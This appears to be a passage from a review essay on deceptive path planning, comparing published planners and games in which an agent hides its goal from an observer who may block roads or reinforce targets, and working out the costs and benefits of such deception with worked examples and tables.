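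Cao and colleagues compared five agents. One was honest, and two used fixed strategies, one from Liu and colleagues and the other from Lewis and Miller. The fourth adjusted its behaviour after every trip in response to the observer's guess. The fifth used Cao and colleagues' own method, DeMP, which makes the same kind of adjustment but also revises its starting point after every second trip, so that later adjustments work better against an observer that keeps changing.

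Liu and colleagues' strategy worked well at first, because the observer had seen hardly any deceptive paths. But it kept to much the same route, which the observer soon learned to recognise. By the last trip, the observer identified the real goal early on the path for every agent except DeMP. The agent that adjusted after each trip failed too, because it was always responding to expectations the observer had since updated. DeMP kept the probability the observer assigned to the real goal lowest throughout, and took increasingly varied routes.

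Cao and colleagues describe DeMP's more varied paths as slightly longer than the others and attribute the difference to its continual exploration. They plot path length as a ratio to the shortest path but don't put a figure on the increase. The reward gives some idea of how much extra distance deception is worth to the agent. The agent earns a bonus equal to the reward for reaching its goal, multiplied by one minus the probability the observer gives that goal. If this is the same reward of 100 that the agent gets for arriving, lowering the observer's probability by one percentage point is worth one horizontal or vertical move, before discounting. With a smaller bonus, DeMP might have taken shorter paths and deceived less.

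Cao and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the real goal, which makes their results harder to interpret. In one place they write that they drew it at random for each trip, and in another that they chose a start and a goal at the beginning of each experiment. If the goal stayed the same for all 400 trips, an observer could have learned to name it without looking at the path. The observer's progress against the fixed strategies would then partly reflect how often the agent went to that goal, which the agent could not hide by changing its route.

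The observer also learned from only one trip at a time, making a single small adjustment after each. An observer that stored all 400 trips and retrained on them might recognise DeMP's older routes when it reused them. The agent would then need more routes, and it would presumably run out of short ones first.

### Friendly and hostile observers at the same time

An agent may want to reveal its goal to one observer and hide it from another, as when a delivery robot needs to signal its destination to the staff but not to a thief. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) plan paths for this case when each observer sees only part of the area. They score how clear a path is to an observer by averaging the probability of the real goal over the time the agent is in view, with more weight on the early part. They also weight each observer by how much its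 opinion matters.

The agent can either mislead the hostile observer with a feint or stay out of its sight.

| What the observers see | Path | Clarity to friendly observer | Clarity to hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Feint | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of sight | 0.540 | 0 |
| Hostile view contains friendly view | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
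| | Feint | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Friendly view contains hostile view | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Feint | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the friend's and the enemy's views overlapped only partly, the agent could make its goal clearer to the friend and less clear to the enemy at the same time by signalling in the area that only the friend could see. When one view contained the other, any loss of clarity for the enemy came with a similar loss for the friend. This is to be expected because both observers reason in the same way and see many of the same moves, so the agent can give them different impressions of its goal only through something that one of them doesn't see or understand.

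In the middle case of the table, the feint wasn't worth making. The friendly observer had a weight of 1 and the hostile observer a weight of 0.25. Yammanuru and colleagues' own formula uses these weights to add how clear the goal is to the friendly observer and how unclear it is to the hostile one. The straight line scores 0.57 and the feint 0.54.

The paper measures only one cost, the loss of clarity. It doesn't report path lengths, and its planner has no penalty for distance. Each path also has the same number of time steps, so an agent on a longer path moves faster instead of arriving later. When the planner ran for longer to make a goal clear, its paths became more and more extreme.

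This matters most in their example with goals in opposite directions, where they call the feint ideal. The feint lowered the clarity score from 0.676 to 0.234, and for part of the trip the observer was almost certain that the decoy was the goal. But an agent that went all the way to a decoy on the opposite side, as far away as the real goal, would travel three times as far as it needed to.

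## When the observer can interfere

If the observer only watches, extra cost is the whole price of deception. If the observer can also block a road or send a pursuer, deception may save the agent more than it costs, as it did for Ornik and Topcu's bank robbers. Extra cost is then only half the account. The net cost of deception is

net cost = extra cost − harm avoided

where the harm avoided is the harm an honest agent would suffer, minus the harm the deceptive agent suffers anyway.

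Suppose a direct trip takes 100 km, but an observer who recognises the goal closes a bridge, which adds 30 km and brings the trip to 130 km. A deceptive route takes 110 km and leads the observer to close a bridge the agent doesn't need. Deception adds 10 km to the direct trip but avoids the 30 km detour, so its net cost is −20 km, or −20% of the optimal cost.

Deception can fail, and an observer may not catch an honest agent anyway, so this detour is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the harmful closure by more than 10/30, or about 33 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 90% to 40% is worth 10 km, but cutting it from 30% to zero isn't. Lewis and Miller's deceptive agent travelled about 10% farther than necessary and lowered its chance of capture by about ten percentage points. By the same calculation, its detour was worthwhile only if capture was at least about as bad as repeating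 the whole trip.

*Deception in Differential Games* (2024) also evaluates deception by its outcome. The observer has to act on the motion it sees, so a deceptive motion succeeds if it changes the observer's decision and ultimately the result of the game.

### What a belief is worth

Suttle and colleagues built a planner for an observer who can make one change to the map, chosen from a fixed list. A change can remove places and roads or alter their costs, but it must keep the start and every possible goal. For each goal G and each change i, the planner first calculates J(G, i), the smoothed version of the optimal cost of a trip from the start to G after the change.

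The observer forms its beliefs in the usual way and gives goal G a probability of b(G). It then makes the change with the highest expected cost to the agent. Suttle and colleagues define two values for such a belief. The observer's value is the cost the observer expects to impose with its best change:

observer's value = max over i of [ sum over G of b(G) × J(G, i) ]

The agent's value is the cost that this same change, i\*, really imposes on a trip to the real goal G\*:

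agent's value = J(G\*, i\*)

Suppose the assassin can put up one roadblock. If it blocks the embassy's side of town, the trip from the start to the embassy grows from 12 blocks to 24, and the museum trip stays at 10. If it blocks the museum's side, the museum trip grows from 10 to 16 and the embassy trip from 12 to 14. The next table uses an alpha of 2 and, for simplicity, ordinary optimal costs.

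| Convoy's place | Probability of embassy | Expected cost, embassy side blocked | Expected cost, museum side blocked | Observer's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 east, 3 north | 95% | 23.3 | 14.1 | 23.3 | 24 |
| 6 north | 50% | 17.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 24 |
| 7 north | 27% | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 14 |
| 8 north | 12% | 11.7 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 14 |

The 12-block route keeps the two goals equally likely for six blocks without adding distance, but this doesn't protect the convoy here. At 50%, the assassin still blocks the embassy's side, because a correct guess there does more damage than a correct guess on the other side. The assassin switches sides only when the embassy's probability falls below 37.5%, so the convoy has to drive at least one block further north.

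If a roadblock adds the same distance wherever the convoy is at the time, the 12-block route becomes 24 blocks long. The route that turns after seven blocks is 14 blocks long, and the museum roadblock adds 2, for a total of 16. Without roadblocks it is 2 blocks longer than the 12-block route, but roadblocks add 10 fewer blocks to it, so it ends up 8 blocks shorter.

The 14-block route works only if the assassin acts at the right moment, because it fools the assassin at just one corner. One block after the convoy turns east, the goals are tied again and the assassin would block the embassy's side, bringing the total to 26 blocks. Turning after eight blocks takes 18 blocks in total and fools the assassin at three corners in a row. Going to the museum first takes 22 and fools the assassin at seven. The less the convoy knows about when the assassin will act, the longer the feint it needs.

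Minimising the observer's value resembles dissimulation. In this example, it pulls the embassy's probability towards 37.5%, where the assassin has no preference between the roadblocks. Stopping there can be dangerous, because at 38% the observer's value is only 15.3 but the agent's value is 24. Minimising the agent's value resembles simulation, because it pushes the belief past the point of indifference to where the observer makes a harmless choice.

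Suttle and colleagues turn either value into a route with the linear programs of Savas and colleagues. They use the value of belief as the penalty for each step, with the same discount for places far from the start. A lower discount factor again produces longer paths. The planner adds up the penalties along the path and does not estimate when the observer will act. It also calculates J from the start, so its observer ignores how far the agent has already come and may block a road behind it.

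### Two grids and a critical window

Suttle and colleagues tested the planner on two grids where the observer could place one obstacle in any of several marked cells. They compared it with Savas and colleagues' planner, which assumes a passive observer, and with a worst-case planner of their own.

The worst-case planner assumes the observer will place the most harmful obstacle at the most harmful moment. It tracks whether each obstacle is present, absent or unknown, and finds the lowest-cost route against the observer's best play. This guarantees that the agent reaches its goal, but the computing time doubles with each additional obstacle site, whereas the value-of-belief planner's computing time grows only in proportion to the number of sites. Suttle and colleagues call the resulting paths clearly deceptive because they are much longer than necessary, but length alone doesn't make a path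 deceptive. This planner ignores the observer's beliefs, so it avoids a risky passage even when the observer has no reason to block it.

In each trial, the agent followed its deceptive policy until the observer acted. The observer placed the obstacle that looked most harmful given its belief at that step, and the agent then took the shortest remaining path. Suttle and colleagues divided the total path length by the length of the shortest path on the original map, so the ratio includes both the deceptive detour and any distance the obstacle added. They repeated this for different intervention times and averaged over ten discount factors.

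The value-of-belief planner did best when the observer acted within the "critical deception window", the period when a small change in the agent's position greatly changes the observer's belief and an obstacle greatly changes the path length. The next table compares the planner's total path lengths with the others'.

| | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Critical window | Steps 1 to 5 | Steps 19 to 30 |
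| Against passive-observer simulation, in the window | Shorter | Much shorter |
| Against passive-observer dissimulation, in the window | Shorter | Mostly shorter to step 26, then longer |
| Against the worst-case planner, in the window | Shorter or similar | Shorter or similar |
| Against passive-observer planners, outside the window | Longer | Mixed |
| Against the worst-case planner, outside the window | Shorter or similar | Shorter or similar |

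The first grid also allows a rough comparison with honesty, because the simulation planner for passive observers returned the shortest path there at every discount factor shown and so behaved like an honest agent. Deception did better than honesty when the observer acted in the first five steps and worse when it acted later, so an agent that expects a slow observer would do better to take the direct route in that grid.

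The size of the saving is harder to judge. Suttle and colleagues plot the ratios but don't give their values, and each average mixes long detours with nearly direct paths. A user would choose one discount factor, and its result could be better or worse than the average. Results from two small grids also can't show how long the window usually is.

### Decoys that aren't worth a visit

The second grid has several decoys, but the observer's obstacles can lengthen the trip to only two of the possible goals. The simulation planner for passive observers detoured towards the other goals at every discount factor shown, and the dissimulation planner did so at a factor of 0.5. These detours added distance without changing where the observer put its obstacle.

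The reason lies in how the observer chooses between two obstacles, i and j. It compares their expected costs, and the difference is

sum over G of b(G) × [ J(G, i) − J(G, j) ]

If neither obstacle affects the trip to some goal, that goal's term is zero whatever probability the observer gives it. Making that goal look likelier reduces all the other terms by the same factor, so the observer still chooses the same obstacle. A planner built for a passive observer has no information about obstacles, so it counts a false belief in any decoy as a success.

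The agent's value rules out this mistake because it changes only when the observer's choice does. The observer's value can change while the choice stays the same, so in principle it allows the mistake. Suppose there is also a park four blocks from the convoy's start that neither roadblock affects. If the observer gives the park a 50% probability and the embassy and the museum 25% each, the observer's value falls from 17 to 10.5, but the observer still blocks the embassy's side. Neither version of the planner wasted distance in this way on the second grid.

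### An opponent who plans for the worst

Suttle and colleagues' observer can act but is still naive. Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *The Eater and the Mover Game*. A Mover walks across an open four-way grid to one of two goals, each with a pile of bananas. After each move, an Eater who doesn't know the real goal eats one banana from either pile or half a banana from each. The Mover wants as few bananas as possible eaten at its real goal. The Eater wants as many as possible eaten there, and plans for whichever real goal would give it the worse result, so it doesn't need to estimate which goal is likelier.

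An ambiguous move takes the Mover closer to both goals or further from both, while an explicit move takes it closer to one and further from the other. In the equilibrium that Rostobaya and colleagues identify, the Mover takes a shortest path and makes all its ambiguous moves first. After an explicit move, the Eater eats at the goal the Mover has just approached. After an ambiguous move, the Eater adds the number of bananas already eaten at each goal to the Mover's remaining distance to that goal. It then eats where the total is lower, or splits the banana between the goals if the totals are equal.

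If the Eater knew the real goal, it would eat one banana there for every move. Let n be the number of ambiguous moves on a shortest path, and Δ the distance from the start to the real goal minus the distance to the decoy. If nothing has been eaten yet and n is greater than the size of Δ, hiding the goal saves

(n + Δ) / 2

bananas. Otherwise it saves n if the real goal is the further one and nothing if it is the nearer one.

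In the convoy example, each move is one block, and a banana could represent one minute that the assassin spends preparing an ambush. Six moves are ambiguous, and the embassy is two blocks farther from the start than the museum, so hiding the goal saves (6 + 2)/2 = 4 of these minutes. The next table applies the Eater's equilibrium strategy to four routes.

| Route | Blocks | Minutes of preparation at the embassy |
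|---|---|---|
| 6 north, then 6 east | 12 | 8 |
| 6 east, then 6 north | 12 | 11 |
| 8 north, then back to the embassy | 16 | 10 |
| Museum first | 20 | 12 |

The two 12-block routes have the same length, but going east first reveals the goal early and gives up three of the four minutes. The feints do little better or worse. While the convoy drives past the sixth block towards the museum, the assassin prepares at the museum, as the convoy wants. But each of these blocks adds another on the way back, and the assassin spends that minute preparing at the embassy. Driving all the way to the museum gives up the entire saving.

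Rostobaya and colleagues prove that a feint never reduces the number of bananas the agent loses to this Eater. Each explicit move towards the decoy adds a later explicit move towards the real goal, which loses the agent one more banana. The feint can save at most one banana during the remaining ambiguous moves, so at best the total loss stays the same. In their example, the agent loses four bananas on the path with the ambiguous moves first, five on a shortest path with the explicit moves first, and six with a feint.

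The Eater gives up some gains for this protection. In another example, an Eater that always splits its banana after ambiguous moves gets 7 instead of 6 if one goal is real, but only 1.5 instead of 3 if the other is. An opponent willing to take that risk might do better on average, but Rostobaya and colleagues' proof doesn't cover such an opponent.

### An opponent who plays the odds

*Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) presents a later game in which the observer maximises its average result. The observer is a defender that knows the starting probability of each of two goals and sends resources to one of them each time the attacker moves. At equilibrium, the defender reinforces the more likely goal only to the extent that the attacker has just come closer to it than ever before, and otherwise reinforces the other goal.

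Against this defender, an attacker bound for the likelier goal faces the same expected resistance as if its goal were known. Taking a longer path doesn't increase that resistance, as long as the path avoids the other goal. The best strategy therefore mixes shortest and longer paths at random, whereas against the Eater it used no longer paths. The mixing helps hide attackers bound for the less likely goal. On one 10-by-10 grid with starting probabilities of 60% and 40%, an attacker bound for the likelier goal faced 15 units of resources on average, and one bound for the other goal faced 6.

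Tests on 20-by-20 grids, with 200 maps for each density of obstacles, compared this equilibrium strategy with deliberate dissimulation and simulation. The equilibrium strategy gained the most, followed by dissimulation and then simulation. With more obstacles, the average gain was smaller, but gains varied more from map to map. Obstacles help the attacker if they keep the routes to the two goals together for longer, and hurt it if they make the routes split early. From some starting points, deception can't gain anything, so the best strategy is a direct path.

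Deception can also leave a defender better off overall. In Pan and colleagues' resource game on a 4-by-4 grid, the defender gains a point each time it reinforces the real asset before the attacker arrives, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches that asset. When the real asset is the one the attacker initially thinks less likely, the defender sends its first unit to the decoy with 29% probability. This wastes a unit but makes its allocations less informative. Its average score is −16.68, which is 19% better than the −20.6 it gets when the attacker knows the real asset.

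Pan and colleagues also tried a defender that always reinforced the real asset. It also scored −16.68 against the equilibrium attacker. But an attacker who knew the defender always did this could identify the asset from the first allocation, and the defender's score would fall to −20.6. Wasting some units prevents the attacker from exploiting the defender in this way.

### The price of deception

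Huang and Zhu (2021), in *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception*, compare whole games with and without secrets. Each robot has private information, such as its target, and knows that the others may be deceiving it. The robots update their beliefs and choose actions over a fixed number of stages, and each tries to minimise its own expected cost. The 2019 version of the paper gives the price of deception as a ratio:

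price of deception = expected cost with complete information / expected cost under deception

Despite its name, a higher price is better. Above 1, deception has lowered the players' total cost, and below 1 it has raised it.

In Huang and Zhu's main example, an evader heads for one of several beachheads while avoiding a pursuer. The evader's target is secret, and so is how well the pursuer can manoeuvre. Learning from the evader's movements greatly reduces the effect of a false initial belief, and in some cases leaves both sides better off. Better manoeuvrability also helps the pursuer, but only slightly. A clumsy pursuer can gain by posing as agile, but an agile pursuer doesn't gain by posing as clumsy. The price of deception can exceed 1, which Huang and Zhu take as a sign that deception may benefit both the deceiver and the deceived.

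The price of deception, however, compares total costs, so it doesn't show who benefits. Suppose each player has a cost of 10 when the beachhead is known, and the two costs are added. If secrecy lowers the evader's cost to 6 and raises the pursuer's to 12, the price of deception is 20/18, or 1.11, although the pursuer is worse off. If it lowers the evader's cost only to 8 and raises the pursuer's to 15, the price is 20/23, or 0.87. The evader gains in both cases, with a net cost of −4 in the first and −2 in the second.
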